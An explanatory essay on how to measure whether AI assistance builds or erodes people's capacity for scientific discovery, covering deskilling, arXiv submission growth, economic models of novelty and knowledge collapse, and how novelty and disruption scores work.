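# Measuring whether AI assistance builds or erodes the human capacity for discovery

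## What a capacity for discovery is and why counting papers does not measure it

Capacity for discovery is the ability of people, singly and as a community, to pose new questions, answer them and judge the answers. It differs from research output, the number of results people produce in a given time. The two often rise together, since a group that gets better at discovery tends to publish more. But output can also rise because writing, coding and calculating become easier, and large language models (LLMs, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text and computer code on request) have made all three easier since late 2022. Researchers who use LLMs publish more, but separate measurements are needed to tell whether they, and science as a whole, are getting better or worse at discovery.

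Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe two views of what scientific institutions are for. On one view they exist to produce knowledge, and a decline in human ability matters only so far as it harms the results. On the other they also exist to train people and certify expertise, so the decline is a loss even if results keep coming. Castellacci and colleagues take the second view, and they seem right that evidence cannot settle the choice. But measurement is useful on either view, because even someone who cares only about results needs to know whether people can catch a wrong answer or think of a question that the AI did not suggest.

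### Three things that can move in different directions

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does a comparable task without it. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, made nearly the same distinction for older software. Effects *with* a computer are improvements while the person uses it, and effects *of* it are lasting changes in the person that result from using it. Salomon expected that some of these changes could be good, for instance when a program makes new demands that stretch a skill.

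Research on learning gives a reason not to infer unassisted performance from assisted performance. *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed decades of work on motor and verbal skills and concluded that performance during training is often an unreliable index of learning. Some training conditions even raise one while lowering the other. People also tend to mistake smooth performance during practice for lasting learning, so self-reports are weak evidence. A researcher who feels more able after a year with AI may be describing how well they perform with it.

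Then there is what the research community explores as a whole, meaning the range of questions under study and how far people build on one another's work. This is not the sum of individual abilities. Imagine ten groups that each solve 10 different problems a year, 100 in all. With AI each group solves 14, but the groups drift towards the same popular problems, and 50 of the 140 solutions repeat another group's. The community has now solved 90 distinct problems. Every group is more productive, nobody has lost any skill, and science covers less ground. (Some of the repeats may be useful as checks, so even this isn't a pure loss.)

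Three terms describe what may happen to unaided performance. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Learning from AI means ending up with better unaided performance than the same person would have had without AI. A student whose scores rise over a year with AI, but would have risen further without it, has not learned from AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) makes the same comparison for assistants that give guidance and hold back answers. Such assistants can prevent losses, but earlier studies had not shown that their users overtake people who never had AI. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, in which a person absorbs an AI system's errors into later reasoning.

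Never-skilling is probably the hardest of these to detect. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a work on medical training, points out that tests assuming people once had a skill don't show a decline if the skill never formed. Unlike an experienced surgeon, a trainee has no earlier score to measure against, so the only informative comparison is with trainees who learned without AI, and they are becoming scarce.

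### A worked example

A hypothetical research group solves 10 problems in the year before it adopts AI and 14 the following year, with AI. Its members also take a test without AI each year, and the group's score falls from 10 to 8.

| Statement | Do the numbers support it? |
|---|---|
| The group solved 40% more problems with AI than it had before. | Yes, though the gain means little if the later problems were easier. |
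| The group scored 20% lower without AI. | Yes. |
| Its members lost skill. | Only if the same people sat equally hard tests and tried equally hard. If two veterans left and two beginners arrived, perhaps nobody lost anything. |
| AI caused the fall in the score. | No. The score might have fallen anyway. |
| Without AI the group would now solve 8 problems a year. | No, unless someone has checked that test points correspond to problems solved. |
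| The group's capacity for discovery fell. | Not by themselves. The test covers answering set questions, and the members may have become better or worse at posing questions and judging answers. |
| Science as a whole now explores more. | No. The numbers concern one group. |

A second group would help show whether AI caused the AI group's fall from 10 to 8. Suppose a similar group that never adopted AI fell from 10 to 9 on the same tests. The best estimate of AI's effect would then be a loss of 1 point, because the AI group fell by 2 and the other group by 1. If the other group had fallen to 7 instead, the estimate would be a gain of 1 point.

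Even if test points did correspond to problems solved, the lower score would reduce the group's yearly total only if AI were missing for more than two thirds of the year. If AI is available for a share *p* of the year, the group solves 14*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 6*p* problems, which exceeds the original 10 whenever *p* is above one third. Undetected error is therefore a better reason to worry about erosion than outages are. If the original 10 answers were all sound, and 5 of the new 14 are wrong in ways that the members can no longer spot, the group has 9 sound results but believes it has 14.

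### Why paper counts mislead now

Paper counts were a doubtful measure even before AI. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that publishing very large numbers of papers in a field tends to entrench the works that are already most cited and make it harder for new ideas to get attention. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a 2025 submission to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan argue more broadly that the number of papers produced has soared while most available indicators of progress have stalled or fallen. They expect AI to widen the gap. The slowdown in progress is harder to establish than the growth in papers, because the evidence for it relies partly on citation measures whose meaning researchers dispute.

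AI reduces the work needed to produce a paper. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) observes that a coherent manuscript used to take a lot of work to prepare, so its existence was a weak sign of effort and selectivity. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, builds an economic model on this point. When ambitious-looking work is hard to produce, weaker researchers struggle to imitate stronger ones, and editors can learn something from what people submit. Making such work easier to produce removes the deterrent to imitation. Papers written in 2016 and 2026 therefore shouldn't be counted as equivalent units.

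The clearest figures come from arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers, mostly before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement (Boboris, 2026), reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Achim cites company reports of growth at commercial publishers too, about 20% at Elsevier in 2025 and more than 30% at Springer Nature, compared with perhaps 4–6% a year for scientific publication over much of the twentieth century.

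ArXiv's second doubling may mean that people are discovering more, or that they are splitting the same discoveries across more papers. Gault (2026) recounts that arXiv's staff report more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of several papers drawn from one study. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault's outlet that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many low-quality papers. Avasthi (2026) objects to treating speed as a symptom of poor work. A researcher with AI agents running analyses overnight can now get from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Both accounts could be true of different authors. We cannot tell them apart from the monthly total, which also includes papers that moderators later reject.

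On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time, a limit Boboris calls a "stopgap". arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide submissions among their members. One month of data is too little to show whether they did so or whether the cap simply affects few people. Either way, later arXiv counts will partly reflect the site's rules, which makes them a worse guide to research activity than before.

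Judging answers is part of the capacity for discovery, and here too volume is a poor guide. Achim cites data from a large manuscript-submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, reviewers accepted about as many invitations as before, or slightly more, but editors had to send about twice as many. Reluctance to review was growing well before LLMs. Achim also cites a count from six journals in ecology and evolution, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

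Other measures of productivity do not justify relying on the paper count, because they do not all rise with it. Castellacci and colleagues compare five measures. Papers per researcher, the share of citations going to AI-assisted work, and speed and quality on writing and coding tasks have all gone up with AI, but novelty and breakthroughs show no matching gain. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the works they cite for the missing gains date from between 2011 and 2023, too early to reveal much about LLMs. They make a stronger point about careers. Hiring and grant committees use publication lists to predict what a person will be able to do, and their predictions get worse when they cannot tell the person's contribution from the machine's.

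### Embeddings and standardised effects

Two technical tools recur in research that tries to do better than counting.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A language model produces the list, which usually has hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. If four papers lie on a map at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), their centre, the average position, is (0, 0). The largest distance of any paper from the centre, which researchers call the knowledge extent of the batch, is 4. Adding a hundred papers evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the centre raises output from 4 papers to 104 but leaves the knowledge extent at 4. One weakness of the measure is that a single eccentric paper 9 units from the centre would more than double it. Distance on the map also doesn't indicate whether a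 paper is correct or important.

A standardised effect, written *d* or given in "SD", is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores, so that results from different tests can be compared. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Suppose people who practised with AI average 62 points on a later test without it, people who practised alone average 66, and the standard deviation is 10. The AI group is then 4/10 = 0.4 SD behind. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised alone did better than about 66% of those who practised with AI. The size of the effect also depends on who took part, because the same 4-point gap would be 0.8 SD among specialists whose standard deviation is only 5.

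### The missing comparison

Any claim that AI has built or eroded a capacity compares what happened with what would have happened without AI, which nobody observes. For individuals, researchers can approximate this comparison by giving AI to some people at random and not to others, then testing everyone without it. But these experiments tend to be short, and a research career lasts decades. Studies of people at work cover longer periods but make it harder to isolate AI's effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study in which experienced endoscopists working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics introduced it than before. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find.

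The difficulty is worse for science as a whole, because there is only one science and so nothing to compare it with. The natural substitute is to compare researchers who use AI with those who don't, but researchers choose whether to use it, and those who do may have been more ambitious or better funded from the start. The essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* gives this caution about the career advantages of AI users, which are associations and may not be effects of AI. AI also affects non-users, who read AI-assisted papers and compete with users for the same reviewers. If AI weakened everyone's judgement equally, comparing users with non-users would show no effect.

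Even sorting people into the two groups is hard. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose any use of LLMs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 1% of mathematics preprints disclosed substantive AI use in March 2026, and 14% did so in August. Some of that rise could be due to authors becoming more willing to disclose their use.

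Some studies compute novelty scores, which use a paper's references or text to estimate how far it departs from earlier work, or the disruption index (CD index), which tracks whether later papers cite a work without also citing its references. Others measure breadth of topics or citation diversity, which is how widely references are spread over fields, ages, formats and levels of fame. These studies examine two groups of papers: AI-method papers, which use AI of any era as a research method, and LLM-assisted papers, whose text shows statistical signs that a language model helped write it. Other studies test people after taking the AI away, follow professionals and trainees over time, or look at fields such as chess and Go, where machines overtook humans years ago.

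## Arguments and economic models of how AI help could build or weaken research ability

The usual reason for expecting AI to weaken research ability is an argument in four steps:

1. Judging whether an AI system's answer is right takes expertise.
2. People gain expertise, and keep it, by practising.
3. AI does the work that used to be the practice.
4. So people who rely on AI slowly lose the ability to judge it, and newcomers never gain it.

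If the argument holds, the loss is also hard to notice, because noticing it requires the ability that is being lost. But some steps in the argument are weaker than others, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

### Testing the erosion argument

Judging an answer takes less expertise when something other than a person can check it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics with the search for battery materials. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, either accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation for a candidate material takes hours and gives only a rough proxy for its stability. Making the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result. Expertise therefore matters less for catching a wrong proof than for catching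 a wrong claim about a material. But a proof assistant only establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. People must still judge whether the statement captures the original question and whether it is worth caring about.

Papers leave out some of what researchers know, which supports the claim that expertise comes from practice. Bisht and colleagues point out that experienced researchers can recognise a curve with the wrong shape or a result that looks too clean without being able to explain fully how they do it. Journals also publish few failures, so someone who reads only published work doesn't learn which approaches people tried and abandoned. But some of this knowledge could be written down. Bisht and colleagues cite Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), who trained a machine-learning model on unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses. The model did better than experienced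 chemists at predicting the conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. If laboratories kept such records, people could presumably learn from them too, and would need less trial and error.

The weakest step in the argument for erosion is the general claim that AI removes practice, since this depends on what people hand over. A researcher can ask AI for an answer, or ask it to criticize an answer they already have. People may also spend the time saved on one skill developing another, so that research skill shifts rather than disappears. But this requires that they spend the saved time on harder work and can learn that work without having done the easier work first. The second condition is doubtful for beginners. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) think an experienced researcher who asks AI to suggest methods loses little, provided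 the researcher understands a method before adopting it. They want newcomers to choose methods, run them and fix the errors without AI until they can do so competently. If they are right, erosion should appear mainly among trainees, and experiments that withdraw AI can test this directly.

### Calculators and colleagues

Heidari and Mohseni consider a version of the objection that AI should be no different from calculators, which ended most arithmetic by hand without harming science. Science routinely continues despite such losses of skill. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could compute by hand what their statistical software computes.

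They answer that when individuals stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding behind it usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers. When AI takes over a task, it can leave no one with that understanding. Earlier tools also automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can perform the whole cycle, including the checking. Their example is Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. The proof used a computer to check more cases than any person could survey. Mathematicians argued over whether it counted as a proof, and came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that any human understands.

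This is a good answer, but it concerns what AI *can* take over, and someone who uses a language model only to reformat a table is still using it much like a calculator. Heidari and Mohseni's reply also leaves out that hardly anyone needs expertise to check a calculator, because it is almost never wrong. If AI became that reliable at research, losing the ability to judge it would matter less. Elsewhere, they grant for the sake of argument that AI outperforms people, but point out that a good record in familiar areas doesn't guarantee accuracy in new ones. Confirming that accuracy takes a check that doesn't rely wholly on the AI. Whether the calculator comparison holds therefore depends on whether such a check could exist without human experts, which seems unlikely for now in slow experimental fields.

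A related objection is that scientists have always trusted results they can't verify themselves, so relying on AI is no different from relying on colleagues. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a colleague's understanding stays within the community, where others can question it and hold the colleague responsible, while an AI output that nobody understands leaves a gap in the community's understanding. This reply doesn't apply where AI explains a result well enough for people to understand it, which they accept can happen. It also implies that most individuals could lose a skill without harm if enough specialists kept it. In that case, average skill could be the wrong thing to measure, and it may be more useful to measure whether each area still has people who can explain and challenge its results.

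Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap between a field's *verified* and *understood* findings as an indicator of how far it depends on AI. A finding is verified if accepted methods have confirmed it, and understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. For example, a field's verified findings could grow from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year while its understood findings grow only from 900 to 1,100. The field would understand more findings than before, but the share it understands would fall from 90% to 55%. Whether that counts as erosion depends on whether people are losing the ability to understand findings or just can't keep up with them.

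### Illusions of understanding

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools appeal to researchers as a way to overcome human limits, but that those same limits can lead researchers who use the tools to believe they understand more than they do. They might then fail to notice a problem. A scientist may mistake a model's accurate predictions for an explanation, or believe that a field is exploring every testable hypothesis when it is exploring only those that suit AI tools. A scientist may also treat an AI tool as having no standpoint when it reflects the standpoints in its data and design.

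These illusions matter for the research community because they hide what Messeri and Crockett call monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest. Scientists may then produce more but understand less. This can happen without anyone losing a skill, so the argument can hold even if the argument that AI erodes skills is wrong.

Part of the case is plausible because people judge their own learning poorly even without AI. But an argument that people can't see their own lack of understanding risks becoming impossible to refute, because scientists' confidence would count as evidence for it. A test would compare what researchers think they can explain with what they do explain when questioned, and check whether the gap is larger among those who use AI.

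### What working scientists expect

The Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily published *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* ("Now That There Is AI, Will Human Research Ability Degenerate?") on October 12, 2026. The article collects six working scientists' answers to that question.

Ye Tao, an engineer who combines data from several sensors, expects researchers' abilities to decay if they hand over their thinking to AI. When a camera and a motion sensor disagree about timing, a researcher should ask where the error comes from, how much a millisecond matters compared with a few tens of microseconds, and whether to fix it in hardware or software. Someone who asks AI for a fix can skip asking why it works and when it would fail. But Ye thinks researchers who define the problem themselves and then have AI challenge their conclusions may end up thinking more deeply. Ye therefore predicts a widening gap between researchers,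 which an average score could hide completely.

Chen Xiaole, a pharmacy researcher, does not expect research ability to decay. Isolating a single active peptide (a short chain of amino acids) used to take weeks or months. Chen describes a Chinese team that faced thousands of peptide sequences from marine products, used AI screening as part of its search, and picked 20 peptides from 96 strong candidates for laboratory tests. In Chen's view, AI frees people from exhaustive sorting, and the definition of research ability changes with the tools. The example shows that the team performed well with AI, but it doesn't show how the team would perform without it. Chen could reasonably reply that sorting peptides unaided is no longer a skill worth testing. Chen and Ye therefore disagree partly about the future and partly about what research ability is.

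Luo Tao, who studies concrete dams, worries most about how AI affects the way researchers come up with questions. Many graduate students now have a language model suggest topics and "innovation points" before they write a proposal, and Luo finds that most of these suggestions rearrange existing work. In Luo's field, good questions often start with an odd crack or a strange reading on site. Bisht and colleagues describe a mechanism that would make the problem worse. Machine learning needs a numerical score to optimise and usually a lot of data, so researchers who choose the tool before the problem look for problems that have both.

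Chen Xi, who maps connections in the brain, has had a better experience. Chen once asked a model what would follow if the errors in aligning brain images were systematic rather than random. The model listed possible causes to check, including slice order and differences in staining. This kind of help is useful, but Chen thought of the question.

Miao Dongjing, a measurement scientist, makes the most testable prediction, which is that people who habitually accept AI output will lose their sense of where an error might be before they lose the ability to correct one. Correction follows standard procedures, while knowing where to look comes from long experience. An exam in which test-takers are shown an error and must fix it could therefore miss the early damage. A better exam would include errors without test-takers being told where they are, or whether there are any. Zhang Zhengde, who works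 on AI for large physics facilities, sees an opposing effect, in which building AI into an experiment makes researchers write down as rules what they had known only from experience.

The answers come from six people chosen by a newspaper, so they are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence of how common the effects are.

### When AI fills the gaps between known answers

Economists have modeled what researchers and others choose to do as AI improves. These models are mostly about incentives, so they can predict a decline even if nobody's skill decays.

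Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, places all possible questions on a line. Science has answered some of them, and people can guess the answers to questions near those, with uncertainty that grows with distance. Decision-makers such as doctors act on a guess only if its uncertainty is below a limit *q*. Scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries improve these decisions, and they choose how far from existing knowledge to look and how hard to search.

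Without AI, a discovery at distance *d* beyond the last known point is worth *d* − *d*²/(6*q*), for distances up to 3*q*. The first term is the length of the stretch of questions that people can now address, and the second is the value they lose to the uncertainty that remains within it. If *q* is 1 and research costs almost nothing, the best distance is about 3, and the discovery is worth 3 − 9/6 = 1.5. As research costs rise, the best distance falls towards 2.

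Gans then gives decision-makers an AI that answers perfectly any question between two known points, as long as the points are close enough together. The largest gap it can fill is its range. It can't help beyond the last known point. A discovery within range is now worth the full *d*, because the AI removes all uncertainty from the new stretch. Scientists respond as follows in the example:

| AI's range | Value of staying within range | Value of ignoring AI | Distance scientists choose |
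|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

In Gans's model, weak AI has no effect on how novel research is, moderate AI makes it less novel, and strong AI makes it more novel than it was without AI. With moderate AI, scientists choose less novel projects, which Gans describes as scientists who "work to the AI". This happens only when research costs are low enough. Above a certain cost, novelty stays flat and then rises as AI improves. Choosing less novel projects makes sense for scientists who care about the immediate value of their work. A planner who also valued later discoveries would keep choosing more novel projects until AI had improved further, so scientists switch too soon over some range of AI capability.

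The scientists in this version do not use AI. In another version of the paper they do, which encourages consolidation because AI makes work inside established areas easier. *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) extends the idea to a whole economy and finds a similar split. AI that covers only small gaps favours incremental research, while AI with broad coverage favours exploration and faster long-run growth.

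The assumption most open to challenge is that AI only fills gaps. Heidari and Mohseni discuss the many mathematical and computer science results that OpenAI released in October 2026, which one of its internal models had found. Counting all of those results as gap-filling would require a very broad definition of a gap. The economic model fits better where new knowledge has to come from experiments and AI predicts results between the measured ones, such as the effect of a 30 mg dose from trials at 10 mg and 50 mg.

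### Distant ideas and faster rivals

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models innovation as combining existing ideas. Firms choose how distant from each other the ideas should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they succeed. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until the next innovation displaces it. AI performs a given share of the research tasks, and a larger share makes all combinations easier but helps distant ones most.

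AI's help with distant combinations should make firms more adventurous, but AI also helps their rivals. A monopoly is worth its yearly profit divided by *r* + *H*, where *r* is the discount rate and *H* is the yearly rate at which new innovations arrive. Suppose *r* is 0.05, and *H* is 0.15 after a modest success but 0.20 after a distant one, because distant successes open up more follow-on work and attract more competitors. The modest success is then worth 5 years of profit and the distant one 4, a penalty of 20%. If AI triples both rates of innovation, the values drop to 2 and about 1.5 years, and the penalty grows to 23%. The full model also counts the larger profits that distant successes bring. Firms turn back to safer combinations when the growing penalty outweighs the help AI gives with distant ones.

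The reversal depends on distant discoveries opening more follow-on work than nearby ones. If they don't, more automation never shortens the distance firms choose. If they do, the timing still depends heavily on the model's settings. In the main simulation, distance rises until AI does about 80% of research tasks and then falls, while the growth rate of knowledge keeps rising because innovations arrive more often. With other plausible-looking settings, distance peaks at about 25% automation and the growth rate of knowledge at about 70%. The settings are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts.

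Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms choose distances shorter than is best for society whenever each discovery adds less than about 172% to existing knowledge, holding automation and the number of research firms fixed. That limit is high enough for the result to cover a wide range of cases. It is less clear how far these findings apply to universities, because academics don't own monopolies. They do compete for priority and attention, which rivals with AI might also take away sooner, but the model doesn't include this.

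### Judgement as a bottleneck

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They model scientific productivity as the product of productivity at these four stages. They think AI is most helpful for searching huge numbers of possible combinations, and that so far it has helped most with design, for instance in predicting protein structures.

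If overall productivity is productivity in design multiplied by productivity in testing, a loss in one can cancel a gain in the other. Suppose AI doubles productivity in design, but researchers become so poor at judging results that their productivity in testing halves. Overall productivity is then unchanged, since 2 × ½ = 1. If productivity in testing falls by only a tenth, overall productivity still rises by 80%, since 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A decline in one human ability therefore doesn't imply a decline in discovery.

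Their work also includes a model of research tasks that distinguishes ordinary scientists from those who are expert in using AI. In the model, better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists have this expertise. On this account, practice with AI builds a separate research ability, and training people to use AI makes later improvements in AI more valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that good judgement across the full range of scientific tasks will stay hard for AI for perhaps ten years. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, says this judgement covers creative guesses at explanations, weighing competing aims, ethical sensitivity, and reasoning beyond the data where data are scarce. According to the erosion argument, people will lose much the same abilities. If both claims are right, human judgement would become scarcer just as AI made it more valuable.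 The October results in mathematics cast doubt on the ten-year assumption for fields where results can be formally checked quickly, but they have less bearing on choosing questions or weighing aims.

### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the most pessimistic of the models. In this model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system and also learns something that could help other programmers. Because the programmer's reward comes almost entirely from the repair, they ignore the benefit to others when deciding how hard to work.

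As AI gives better advice about particular cases, people gain less from working those cases out themselves, so they make less effort and add less to general knowledge. Each person is acting reasonably, and their decisions are at first better than before. But general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so it needs constant renewal.

If *X* is the stock of general knowledge (strictly, how precisely the community knows the general facts), *E* is what this generation's effort adds, and *s* is how fast the world changes, the next generation inherits a stock given by

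1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *s*.

If *X* = 5, *E* = 5 and *s* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the next generation also inherits 5 and the stock is stable. If AI advice then halves the contribution *E* to 2.5, the next generation inherits about 4.3, and the stock would eventually settle near 3.9 if the contribution stayed at 2.5. But in the model, people reduce their effort again, because effort brings less benefit when there is less general knowledge to combine it with.

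This spiral can end in collapse if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. The elasticity of effort is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, and the critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in reward cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, a community with any general knowledge settles at a positive level of it, although more accurate AI makes that level lower. Above 4, a community whose general knowledge falls below a threshold declines to zero, and sufficiently accurate AI removes the positive level, so every community declines to zero. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare is highest at some finite accuracy and declines beyond it.

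Acemoglu and colleagues conclude from their model that better pooling of what people learn always helps. They also conclude that a regulator could add noise to AI advice to keep people learning, and could first suppress the advice entirely if the stock of knowledge had fallen too low. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal of the model, calls this second remedy politically infeasible. It is hard to imagine patients accepting deliberately worse medical advice.

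The more serious objection in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. Acemoglu and colleagues note that institutions can lower it, for instance by requiring a minimum number of years of medical training. Doctoral programmes probably lower it in research too, which is some reason to doubt that it exceeds 4 in science, though not a strong one while it remains unmeasured. The appraisal also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in an extension where AI generates some new general knowledge without human effort. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but better case-specific advice still lowers it.

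Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. Real communities have older members who teach, and people who enjoy learning regardless of the reward. Robbins argues that including the older generation would change the model's stability results. Older teachers would surely slow a decline, but they could prevent one only if their students kept learning enough to teach others.

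The model differs from the erosion argument because the people in it never lose any ability. Each generation could learn as well as the last but chooses to learn less. Tests of skill might therefore miss the problem, and how much people contribute to shared knowledge would be a closer indicator. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the model, but it may not mean less new knowledge if most of the missing posts would have repeated old questions.

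In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a companion model of AI that pools people's beliefs and feeds them back to them. They find that specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system worsens learning in at least one respect. If that carries over to science, it would matter whether researchers use many specialised systems or all consult the same one.

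### What each model predicts

Gans and Bazzichi and colleagues could both explain a fall in the novelty of research. Gans would conclude that AI is not yet good enough and expect novelty to recover as AI improves. Bazzichi and colleagues would conclude that automation has gone past the point where it encourages bold work, and that more automation would reduce novelty further. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to track novelty as AI improves, preferably in several fields where AI is at different stages, using a score that reflects the distance between ideas reasonably well.

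| Argument or model | Indicator to watch | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion argument | Finding hidden errors without AI | Falls among heavy users, probably most among beginners | Heavy users do as well as similar people who never had AI |
| Gans, *A Quest for AI Knowledge* | Distance of new work from existing knowledge | Flat, then lower, then higher as AI improves; no dip where research is costly | Novelty rises steadily from the weakest AI onward |
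| Bazzichi and colleagues | Distance between the ideas that firms combine | Can rise and then fall as AI does more of the work | Distance falls even where distant discoveries open no extra follow-on work |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Productivity of scientists, by field and stage | Rises most where more scientists are expert in AI; weak stages hold it back | Gains are the same whatever the level of AI expertise |
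| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | Effort spent on learning, and contributions to shared knowledge | Both fall as AI advice improves, even while decisions get better | Effort and contributions hold steady as advice improves |
| Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues | Accuracy of a community's beliefs, topic by topic | Worsens somewhere when one global system replaces specialised ones | Accuracy holds or improves on every topic |

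## How novelty and disruption scores work and how far they can be trusted

The models of Gans and of Bazzichi and colleagues predict changes in how far new research departs from existing knowledge, so testing them requires a measure of that distance. Most novelty scores are available as soon as a paper appears, but the disruption index depends on later citations and takes years to stabilize.

In *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) review 37 works and point out that no knowledge base covers every discipline and period. A novelty score can therefore only indicate how new a paper is relative to the papers chosen for comparison.

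### Four kinds of novelty score

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, proposed the best-known score based on references. It treats unusual pairs of cited journals as a sign that a paper combines ideas that people rarely combine. The procedure is as follows:

1. List every pair of journals in the paper's references.
2. Count how often each pair occurs across all papers published that year.
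3. Shuffle the citations many times by computer, keeping the number that each paper gives and receives, and count how often the pair occurs by chance.
4. Subtract the average chance count from the real count, and divide by the standard deviation of the chance counts. The result is the pair's *z*-score.
5. Rank the paper's pairs by *z*-score. The median shows how conventional the paper is, and the tenth percentile shows how unusual its most unusual pairs are.

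If a pair of journals occurs 40 times, and chance would produce an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair's *z*-score is (40 − 100)/20 = −3. Uzzi and colleagues count a paper as novel if the tenth percentile of its pairs' *z*-scores is below zero. However, journals are a crude stand-in for ideas. A chemist who mentions an ecology paper in passing gets the same credit as one who borrows a method from it, and a brilliant argument built from familiar sources gets no credit.

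Other scores use the paper's text. In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers trace the origin of new ideas by finding words and phrases that no earlier paper contains, or new combinations of old ones. They can measure an idea's impact by counting the later papers that reuse the wording. This works well when a discovery gets a new name, as a new virus or material does. But the method also counts new names for old ideas as novel and misses new ideas described in ordinary words.

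Embeddings make novelty scores less dependent on exact wording. One common score is the distance between a paper's embedding and that of the nearest earlier paper. If a new paper lies at (3, 4) and the earlier ones at (3, 2) and (0, 0), the distances are 2 and 5, so the score is 2. Variants measure how many other papers lie nearby, or how far apart the paper's references are. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) combines several distance measures and acknowledges that the scores do not fully match peer judgements. One possible reason, which Arleo gives in *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, is that strange jargon can place a paper far from earlier work even if its central idea is old.

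In the newest approach, a language model reads the paper, often alongside related work, and rates its novelty. A model can follow an argument, which a phrase count can't, but confident writing can skew its rating. Arleo built a scoring tool with a panel of AI judges and tested an early version on a fabricated paper with invented units and no data. The tool gave the paper 0.70, or "Moderately Novel". After Arleo added a check for empirical grounding, the score dropped to 0.40.

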